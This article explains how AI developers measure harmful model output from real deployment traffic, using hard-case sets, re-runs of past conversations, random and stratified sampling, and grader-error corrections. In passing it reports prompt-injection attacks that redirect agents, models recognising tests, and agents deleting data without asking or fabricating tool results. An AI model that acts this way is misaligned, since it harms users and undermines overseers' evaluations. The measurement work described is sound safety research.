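# Building safety evaluations from real deployment traffic

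## What a traffic-derived safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model produces output that its developer regards as harmful. The evaluator gives the model a set of inputs, and a grader, either a person or another model, labels whether each reply shows a given harm. The inputs may be single questions, long conversations, or tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using software tools to run commands and send messages. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release.

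A traffic-derived safety evaluation takes its inputs from production traffic, meaning the conversations and agent tasks that a deployed model handles for real users. Many other evaluations use inputs that evaluators wrote or generated for the test. The source of the inputs strongly affects what the result means.

### Where the inputs come from

Many safety benchmarks are lists of prompts that a user might type to get dangerous information or illegal advice. Some come with their own grader, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes, while Meta and IBM have each trained general-purpose graders that also identify the type of risk. These tests can run over several turns. *DailySafe* (2026) sends every model the same series of user messages and pictures, and a second model judges whether the replies were safe and, separately, whether they helped.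 The fixed script makes the models comparable, but it also means that the user messages don't change in response to the model's replies.

Evaluators can also generate test cases automatically. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates whole scenarios for agents, and found that a middle group of five models had attack success rates of around 50%. Companies outside the AI labs test their own products in similar ways. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations before customers use them. Each batch takes under ten minutes. In these simulations, tools that would change a real account return made-up responses in the right format.

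Other inputs come from people and programs that set out to break the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. It also reports on 1,810 attacks from the testing firm Gray Swan that hide instructions in outside content to redirect an agent. An attacker who makes 15 attempts at a scenario has an estimated 8.5% chance, on average, of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't measure how many users are attackers.

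All these inputs give a limited picture of ordinary use because somebody had to think of them or of the program that wrote them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) argues that test suites may be too narrow to cover what people do with a model, that they lean towards prompts likely to cause failures, and that models sometimes recognise them as tests, which may change how they behave. Production traffic already contains the variety of real use, so nobody has to anticipate it.

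### Three uses of traffic

A developer can use production traffic to find out whether a model can fail, how often it will fail, or how often it already fails. Each purpose needs a different selection of conversations.

To see whether a model can fail, developers keep a hard-case set, a fixed set of real conversations chosen because they are difficult or because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI calls its version Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, because an older set had become too easy to show further progress. A separate set holds conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Hard-case sets produce more failures than a random sample of the same size. If a model fails on a fifth of the cases, a thousand conversations yield about 200 failures to study and compare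 with those of the previous model. If the same harm occurs in 20 of every 100,000 ordinary turns, a thousand random turns will most likely yield none.

To estimate how often a model will fail, the developer needs a sample that nobody has picked for difficulty. The new model being tested, called the candidate model, has no traffic yet, so the developer uses its predecessor's. The developer draws user messages at random from old conversations, cuts each conversation off just after the chosen message, and has the candidate write the next reply. The shortened conversation is called a prefix, and the procedure is called deployment simulation. The share of new replies that show a given harm is used to forecast the harm's prevalence. Prevalence is the share of all turns, conversations or (on a social media platform) views in which the harm occurs, and is often stated per 100,000. Williams and colleagues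 found these forecasts informative overall, though some were far off.

The same procedure can also compare two models on identical tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

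After releasing a model, the developer can sample its conversations with users and grade the replies. This measures how often the model actually fails in use, and nothing needs re-running. Outsiders with access to conversations can do it too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South and found that risk did not decline across model versions. The data are limited for the newest version, GPT-5.2, with between 30 and 282 conversations per country. Each version also answered different questions from different people, a weakness common to live data that a re-run avoids by giving both models identical prefixes.

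Live measurement and re-running can also measure different things. The GPT-5.5 forecasts covered the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected lower rates of harmful replies in actual use.

Terminology varies. Williams and colleagues count hard-case sets among "traditional" evaluations even though the conversations are real. This makes sense because when conversations are selected for difficulty, the failure rate depends on how they were chosen, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary traffic.

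### One conversation, step by step

The following example applies the method of Williams and colleagues to an invented conversation. A tenant asks a chatbot for a firm letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the chatbot writes one. In her second message, she asks for something more frightening, with a line saying that she knows which school his children attend. The chatbot keeps the letter firm but leaves out the children. In her third message, she asks how to withhold rent legally.

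The company's servers log all of this. Some weeks later, a program checks whether the conversation is eligible for testing, based on which product the tenant was using and whether her settings allow the company to use her data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so a photograph of the boiler would have excluded her conversation. She attached nothing, and the conversation stays in.

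Software then de-identifies the conversation by removing the link to her account, her name and address, and the landlord's name. The sampling program draws from individual user messages, so each of her three has the same chance of being picked, and it picks the second. Everything after that message is then removed, including the old model's reply. The remaining text, called the prefix, contains her first request, the first letter, and her request to make it frightening.

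The candidate model receives this prefix in a setting as close as possible to the live product, and continues as if it had written the first letter itself. Suppose it complies and adds the school. A grader model then reads the exchange and labels only the last reply, following instructions that the company fixed in advance. The instructions define harassment as abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person, and the grader marks the reply as harassment.

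Graders make mistakes, and a few mistakes can change a score. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4 on the hate category of OpenAI's hard-case set, with 86.8% of its replies passing compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

The last step is to count the replies the grader flags. If the sample holds 100,000 prefixes and the grader finds harassment in 20 of the new replies, including the one to the tenant, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns. The simulation stops after one reply, so the company never learns whether the tenant would have sent the letter or objected to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. If the company releases the model, it can check how far off the forecast was by applying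 the same grader, with the same instructions, to the new live traffic.

The tenant's conversation might have gone into the hard-case set if the old model had written the threat and a reviewer had noticed. Every later model would then have been tested on it.

### How 20% and 20 per 100,000 can describe the same model

Suppose that out of 100,000 turns of ordinary use, 100 resemble the tenant's second message and the other 99,900 are recipes, spreadsheets and homework, on which the model never produces a threat. The model fails on 20 of the 100 difficult turns. Because the denominators differ, the same behavior gives a failure rate of 20% on a hard-case set made up of such turns and 0.02% (20 per 100,000) in a random sample of all turns.

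In general, if *h* is the share of hard turns in the traffic,

prevalence = *h* × (failure rate on hard turns) + (1 − *h*) × (failure rate on all other turns).

A hard-case set supplies one of the three quantities on the right, the failure rate on hard turns. If requests like the tenant's made up one turn in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, prevalence would drop to 2 per 100,000 while the hard-case score stayed at 20%. The last term can add substantially to prevalence even when ordinary turns rarely fail, because nearly all turns are ordinary. A failure rate of only 0.01% on those turns would add about 10 cases per 100,000, raising the total in the original example by half.

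Real models show gaps of this size. GPT-5.5 failed on about 18% of the harassment cases in OpenAI's hard-case set, and from a re-run of ordinary conversations OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of its turns, or 56 per 100,000, would potentially violate the harassment policy. For the earlier GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set the hard-case results beside rates they measured in live traffic after release:

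| Harm | Failures on hard cases | Cases per 100,000 turns in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The hard-case failure rates in the middle column can't be converted into the live-traffic rates in the right-hand column by a fixed factor. GPT-5.4 failed less than half as often on hard cases involving sexual content as on those involving violence, yet the sexual content was eight times as common in live traffic. It failed on none of the hard cases for non-violent wrongdoing, but users still received such replies at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000. A developer who ranked these problems by hard-case score would therefore be wrong about which are most common in live traffic.

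Small rates are not reassuring either, because a rate of 20 per 100,000 comes to 200,000 harmful replies in every billion turns. A random sample also cannot show failures that are rarer than a certain rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages for the company's own experiments. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, so developers still need hard cases and deliberate attacks to look for it.

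### Private, incomplete and out of date

The best way to learn what a model does in ordinary use is to test it on a random sample of what its users will ask, but nobody has that sample before release. A developer does have a record of what people asked an earlier model, but that record is a poor basis for public science.

Deployment traffic is private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and their disputes with landlords, and it is unclear whether they have agreed to let those conversations be used as test material. Laboratories usually cannot share the logs with academics or safety organisations. As OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog, this means the most informative evidence about a model is often available only to the company that built it. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw a fresh sample from its logs to check the rates in the table.

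The record is also incomplete, because the eligibility rules remove whole groups of users and kinds of use. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the filtered ChatGPT traffic they sampled, which excludes business accounts and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

The conversations are also old by the time anyone uses them. The prefixes behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts came from conversations with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. The live traffic used to test those forecasts began on 12 March, nearly six weeks after the last of those conversations.

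## Measuring how often harm occurs from a random sample

Even with old and incomplete logs, a developer can estimate how often harm occurs in the traffic they cover by grading a random sample of the conversations. Social media companies adopted this method before chatbots came into wide use, because they needed to know how often people saw harmful posts that nobody had reported.

### What makes a sample representative

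To be representative in the statistical sense, a sample must give every unit in the target population a known chance of selection above zero. The developer first defines that population, such as every turn that a chatbot handled in March, and chooses the unit to count, which may be a turn, a conversation, a user or a view. People often use "representative" more loosely, for any sample that looks varied or realistic.

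The chances don't have to be equal. If the sampling program is ten times as likely to pick a given Hindi turn as a given English one, the developer gives each Hindi turn a tenth of the weight when calculating the rate. In general, let *πᵢ* be the chance of selecting unit *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the unit is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Adding over the sampled units,

estimated prevalence = Σ(*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*) ÷ Σ(1 / *πᵢ*).

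When all the chances are equal, this is simply the harmful share of the sample.

Weighting can't make a hard-case set representative, because nobody knows how likely a reviewer was to notice and save each conversation. It also can't account for people whose conversations never reach the sampling program, since their chance of selection is zero.

### Turns, conversations and users

The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate of harm. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot for a week and each has ten conversations of ten turns, for a total of 100,000 turns. Twenty of the replies contain harassment. The table compares a week in which one person receives all 20 with a week in which 20 people receive one each.

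| Unit | One user receives all 20, in two conversations | Twenty users receive one each |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20 of 100,000 (0.02%) | 20 of 100,000 (0.02%) |
| Conversations | 2 of 10,000 (0.02%) | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) |
| Users | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |

The rate per turn is the same in both weeks, but the share of users affected differs by a factor of 20. Counting turns also gives heavy users more influence. Someone who sends 500 messages a week counts fifty times as much as someone who sends ten. Williams and colleagues sample turns, so their rates measure how often replies are harmful but don't show how many people received a harmful one.

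### Why platforms count views

On social media, harm can be measured per view as well as per post, because one post may have a million readers and another none. Facebook began publishing its internal measurements in 2018. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, explained that the company cared most about how often people saw forbidden content, as a share of everything they saw. Schultz argued that a piece of hate speech people see a million times in ten minutes does far more damage than one they see ten times in half an hour.

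Facebook therefore samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook (2019) compared this to regulators testing the concentration of nitrogen dioxide in the air people breathe. The sample includes harmful posts that people saw before the company removed them or while they awaited review, as well as those the company wrongly left alone or never detected.

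Platforms publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) reported a rate of over 97% for hate speech but preferred prevalence, because the proactive rate leaves out whatever the company failed to find. If a platform had a million hateful posts and removed only one, its proactive rate would be 100% as long as it found that post before any user reported it.

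Since 2017, YouTube has tracked a similar figure, the violative view rate, which is the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* favors this rate over removal time because one video may stay up for more than a day and get 100 views, while another reaches thousands of people in its first few hours. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate excludes spam.

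Human reviewers have done most of the labelling. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) describes sending samples to reviewers who work in different languages and regions, because whether a post is hateful can depend on local context. At YouTube, reviewers can ask experienced colleagues or language experts for help, and the company waits 14 days after each quarter ends so they can correct mistakes. The YouTube details come from *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid an MIT statistician to write.

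Those sources supply the older figures below, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) the recent ones.

| Platform and type of content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hate speech | July–September 2020 | 0.10–0.11% |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | January–March 2021 | 0.18% |
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
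| Instagram, violent and graphic content | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |

In the per-100,000 terms used for chatbots, Facebook's rate for violent content is 200 to 210 views.

Even at rates this low, most people can see some of the content. If 0.1% of views contain hate speech and these views fall evenly across users, someone who looks at 200 posts a day has about a 75% chance of seeing at least one hateful post in a week. Pinterest's measurement team distinguishes prevalence from "user reach", the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violation. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) treat user reach as a separate problem because estimating it means sampling users first and then views within each user. They also found that prevalence correlates only weakly with the number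 of confirmed user reports, so a platform can't measure prevalence by counting reports.

### Rules, audits and critics

Prevalence measures violations of a company's own rules, so it can change when the rules do. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate to stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025. Meta loosened its hate speech policies the same year. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that the first figures after the change showed more violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, although Meta described overall prevalence as largely unchanged in most areas. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so a steady rate doesn't show that people saw the same amount of hostility as before.

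Outside checks have mostly examined how the figures are calculated. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated against the specified criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). EY's work covered how data was collected, moved and aggregated, according to Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022). EY also found that Meta's internal controls were working, Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he had no access to the underlying data or code and didn't evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

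Critics object that the rules leave out some kinds of harm. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who worked on child safety at Meta, testified to Congress that executives knew about harm on Instagram and chose not to make meaningful changes. Media Matters argues that narrow rules made the company's child-safety statistics look good. For example, the rules didn't clearly forbid adults from filling the comments under a teenager's posts with kiss emojis, and prevalence doesn't count behaviour that breaks no rule. Béjar wanted a different measure, and Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* describes his survey of bad experiences, which was designed to represent all Instagram users. Surveys can find harm that no policy mentions, though they rely on people's memories and on each person's idea of what was bad.

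In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users in five areas, including hate speech and the equal enforcement of its rules (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). A judge later set the penalty at $25 billion (Scripps News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The jury reviewed executives' public statements about moderation, so the verdict isn't a ruling on the sampling method.

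An AI developer's instructions to its grader define what counts as harm, so the measured rate of harm leaves out any reply that hurts someone in a way the instructions don't mention.

### Testing hate-speech detectors on one day of Twitter

Random samples are also useful for testing software that detects harm. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from about 375 million tweets, nearly all of those posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the label that most of them chose. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets.

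On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses. They scored each detector by average precision. A detector ranks posts from most to least likely to be hateful, and precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Average precision combines the precision at every possible cut-off in the ranking, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

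| Test material | Average precision across detectors |
|---|---|
| HateCheck (written test cases) | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets from one day | 9.4% |

For English, the widely used Perspective API scored 95.1% on HateCheck, 58.9% on the academic datasets and 10.1% on the random tweets. The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% on random tweets across European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

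Part of the drop comes from the rarity of hate speech. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If half the posts in a test are hateful, 95% of its flags will be correct. If 0.7% are hateful, as on that day, only 11% will be, because 5% of the harmless posts outnumber all the hateful ones. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but most of its flags in real traffic are false alarms, which a benchmark full of hateful posts would not show.

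Tonneau and colleagues also found that offensive but not hateful posts, such as ordinary insults, were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 posts that detectors ranked highest. Academic datasets contained too little political hate, which accounted for up to 66% of hateful tweets in German. Detectors did better where the groups targeted in the academic data more closely matched those targeted on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data available.

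To catch more than 80% of the hate with these detectors, moderators would have to read at least 10% of the day's tweets, which is 5.1 million tweets in English alone. Reading 1% would catch between 20% and 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries.

The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The data cover one day on one platform and count posts, because Tonneau and colleagues had no record of views. Their results conflict with surveys in which two thirds of users report often encountering hate speech. They suggest that this may be partly because recommendation algorithms show hateful posts to more people than the number of posts implies. Surveys also count people rather than posts, which would widen the gap further.

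### How large a sample rare harms need

HateDay's sample for Kenya contained 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000. Another random sample of the same size from the same day would probably have contained a different number. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this variation, runs from about 21 to 44 hateful tweets per 20,000, so the highest plausible rate is about double the lowest.

Chatbot harms can be very rare. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 turns will contain ten cases on average, but it could contain six or fifteen by chance. A developer who finds ten gets a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 per 100,000. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events and has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. Precision therefore depends on the number of harmful cases found. Narrowing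 the interval to about 20% either side of the estimate takes around 100 cases, which at this rate means grading a million turns.

Comparing two models takes an even larger sample. Suppose the old model produces harassment in 10 of every 100,000 turns and the candidate in 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 780,000 turns from each model.

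A sample that contains no cases still puts an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a developer who finds none can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 100,000 turns with no cases, the upper bound is 3 per 100,000, which still allows 30,000 cases in every billion turns. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million turns with no cases.

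All these figures depend on the program picking each turn independently. If it picks whole conversations and the grader reads every turn in them, ten cases may come from one angry exchange and provide little more information than a single case would, so the developer has to calculate the interval from the variation between conversations.

### Choosing where to spend the labels

When labels are expensive, stratified sampling can produce a better estimate from the same number. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples more heavily from the groups where harm is likely. It then combines the results according to each group's real size:

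estimated prevalence = Σ (stratum's share of traffic × harm rate found in that stratum).

YouTube uses this method. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and the company divides views into four levels of risk plus a group for videos with no score yet. It adjusts the number it samples from each group every day, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett illustrates the effect with an invented population in which 0.2% of views violate the rules. Out of 4,000 sampled views, 256 come from a high-risk group that makes up only 1% of viewing. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 would have a standard error of 0.071. Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, which is the margin YouTube reports for a quarter. (Barnett's conclusion mistakenly gives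 that figure as the violation rate itself, which his own table puts at 0.18%.)

The gain can be larger when harm is rarer. Suppose that a classifier flags 1% of a chatbot's turns. Harm occurs at 900 per 100,000 among the flagged turns and at 1 per 100,000 elsewhere, so the overall rate is

0.01 × 900 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 10 per 100,000.

The developer can afford 20,000 labels. A simple random sample would contain about two harmful turns, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 7 per 100,000, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. For a stratified sample, the standard error is

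√ Σ (*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *W* is a stratum's share of traffic, *p* its harm rate and *n* the number of labels spent on it. This is smallest when each stratum receives labels in proportion to *W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Here the best split is about 4,600 labels for the flagged turns and 15,400 for the rest. The standard error falls to about 3 per 100,000, as good as a simple random sample of 120,000 turns.

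More than three quarters of the labels still go to turns the classifier did not flag. These labels are a poor check for harm that the classifier misses. If none of the 15,400 turns is harmful, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 20 per 100,000 on the rate of harm in unflagged traffic, double the overall rate the developer is trying to measure.

Suppose the classifier misses half the harm, perhaps because some users have learned to phrase requests to evade it. The overall rate is still 10 per 100,000, half of it from flagged turns and half from the rest. Even with the best allocation, the standard error is now about 5.5, so most of the gain is lost. With the original allocation, there is a 46% chance that the developer finds no harmful turn among the 15,400 unflagged turns it labels. It would then estimate the rate at about 5 per 100,000, half the true value, and the usual formula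 would give a small standard error because it treats the unflagged traffic as free of harm. If the sample includes one harmful unflagged turn, the estimate jumps by more than 6 per 100,000. The method is right on average over many samples, but a developer usually has only one. Labelling only the flagged turns would be worse, because the developer would never find the missed half, however many turns it labelled.

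Pinterest chooses each item with a probability that rises with its views and risk score, rather than sampling from fixed groups, then divides by that probability when calculating the rate. At the same labelling cost, this found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues note that less accurate risk scores make the estimate noisier but not biased. Whenever they update the scoring model, they compare estimates made with the old and new scores.

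### Failures too rare to sample

Even a good stratified sample has trouble measuring failures that happen once in millions of turns. If the model writes only one reply to each prefix, the measured rate is also ambiguous. A rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean that ten prefixes out of 100,000 always produce harm, or that every prefix does so one time in 10,000. In the first case, the developer can study those ten requests and fix what they have in common, but in the second, any user might receive a harmful reply to an ordinary question.

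Several research groups have therefore looked at the chance that a single prompt produces harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they test more prompts, so they extend the trend to predict what will happen with more prompts than they tested. Their forecasts for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. The forecasts depend on the trend continuing, so they would miss a dangerous kind of request that the test prompts don't resemble.

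*Importance sampling* measures these small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) begins by making an unsafe version of the model, using activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it writes. The unsafe version produces harmful replies often enough to study. Each one then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

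chance of harm = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model ÷ probability under unsafe model].

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain threat, that threat counts as one thousandth of a case. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, while sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful replies. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely reproduces.

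At least one of these methods, steering, requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RareTrap, which also works on models available only through a paid interface. It estimates how often severe behaviour occurs across a defined distribution of prompts. The researchers found that its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever they ran both, but they make no claim about its accuracy for events too rare to check that way.

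To turn any of these results into a forecast for real users, a developer needs to know how common each kind of prompt is, which a random sample of traffic can show. Averaging the estimated chance of harm over randomly chosen prefixes gives the prevalence of harm with less noise than grading one reply to each prefix. For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest the simpler method of oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

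### When the grader's mistakes outnumber the harms

So far the examples have treated every label as correct. When harm is rare, even a very accurate grader can produce a badly wrong rate. A grader's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true rate of harm, the rate of flags, *q*, is

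*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If 10 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.05% false-positive rate correctly flags nine harmful replies per 100,000 and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. The developer sees 59 flags, nearly six times the true number of harmful replies.

Rearranging the equation gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

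*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is exactly 10 per 100,000. But *f* has to be known very precisely. If the developer puts *f* at 0.04% when it is really 0.05%, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000. If the developer puts it at 0.06%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. For uncertainty in *f* to add only about 1 per 100,000 to the standard error, people would have to check the grader's decisions on around five million harmless replies.

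Having people check the flags takes much less work. A reviewer can read all 59 flagged replies and remove the 50 false positives, leaving nine confirmed cases. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 10 harmful replies. The sensitivity is still uncertain, because measuring it requires finding the harmful replies that the grader missed among nearly 100,000 unflagged ones.

False positives also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the flags rise only from 59 to 68, or about 15%. A forecast of half the true rate would therefore seem almost right if the same grader had labelled both the forecast data and the live traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect.

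Changes in labelling can also look like changes in harm. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says only that prevalence "appeared to increase", and attributes this to better training and new procedures for reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same explanation for increases in nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and in bullying on Facebook. In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. The following report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but the new way of measuring could explain some of the fall.

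Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labels. The model must pass a test on expert-labelled items before Pinterest relies on it for a given policy, and people continue to check a random selection of its daily decisions. On the expert-labelled items, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. That comparison doesn't show how well the model measures very rare violations, where a false-positive rate of a few hundredths of a percent matters. Dobi and colleagues include the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option but prefer to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor the error rates over time. They found that inconsistent labelling and changes in topic often caused more of the daily variation than sampling did, and they note that a larger sample alone doesn't help when labelling is the problem.

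### Prevalence ignores severity

A perfectly measured rate still counts every violation equally. Schultz's formula for Facebook was

total impact = views of violating content × impact per view,

but he said that the company had no way to put a number on the second part. Nobody could say by what percentage terrorist propaganda was worse than graphic violence. Facebook therefore reported views for each type of content separately, and used its judgement to decide which cases its reviewers should handle first.

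The same difficulty arises with chatbots. Suppose a model writes insults in 60 of every 100,000 turns and gives useful help with a poison in one turn out of ten million, or 0.01 per 100,000. If the help is 1,000 times as bad as an insult, the insults do six times as much total harm, but if it is 10,000 times as bad, the help does more. Which behavior does more harm therefore depends on how much worse the help is judged to be, and sampling more turns can't determine that.

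Severity can also vary within a single category. Schultz gave the example of a naked photograph, which breaks Facebook's rules whoever posts it. If a man posts it to take revenge on a woman who has left him, Facebook considers the harm greater and moves it up the queue for removal, but each view of it counts the same in the prevalence figure as a view of any other nude picture.

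## Re-running past conversations with a new model before release

A developer can measure how often a behavior occurs in a deployed model by sampling its conversations at random, but can only forecast the rate for a candidate model, which has no users yet. OpenAI has tested deployment simulation, its method of forecasting these rates from an earlier model's conversations, on three of its own releases. The forecasts got the direction of nearly every large change right. For the most closely tested release, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

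### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X replies to prefixes from model Y's traffic. For each category of harm, they assume that

rate in X's live traffic ≈ rate in the simulation X → Y.

Re-running past conversations with a new model works if people bring the new model the same kinds of conversation that they brought the previous model, and if the new model behaves in the simulation as it will in the live product.

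Once X has replied to a random sample of prefixes, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer hasn't listed. The audit comes before the forecast so that the developer can write a grader for anything new and forecast its rate too. The developer then freezes the graders' instructions, because rewording them after seeing live traffic could make the forecast and observed rates match without improving the forecasting method.

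The forecasts can inform the decision whether to release X. After release, the same graders label X's live traffic, which shows how close each forecast was and whether it at least got the direction right. A second audit, of the live traffic, checks for important kinds of misbehaviour that the first audit missed.

Developers can grade the same batch of simulated replies for every category of harm, so they only have to write another grader to track a new one. With hard-case sets, they have to collect separate conversations for each harm.

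The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The first set of prefixes came from GPT-5 conversations, so the forecasts cover the three later models.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as harassment, praise for extremist causes, and replies that encourage someone to depend emotionally on the chatbot. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading. For the second group, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The "fabricated facts" category depends on this, because it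 covers statements the candidate presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they aren't.

### Two simpler forecasts

To justify the effort, a simulation should be more accurate than forecasts that take less work. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one, and making it doesn't require a candidate model.

The other baseline uses OpenAI's hard-case set. No fixed factor converts hard-case failures into live rates for every harm, so Williams and colleagues fitted a separate line for each category:

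log(live rate) = *α* × log(failure rate on hard cases) + *β*.

They estimated *α* and *β* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then plugged in GPT-5.4's hard-case result. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and hard cases exist for only nine of the 20 categories. Still, hard cases come from real conversations, so they should be a stronger baseline than invented prompts.

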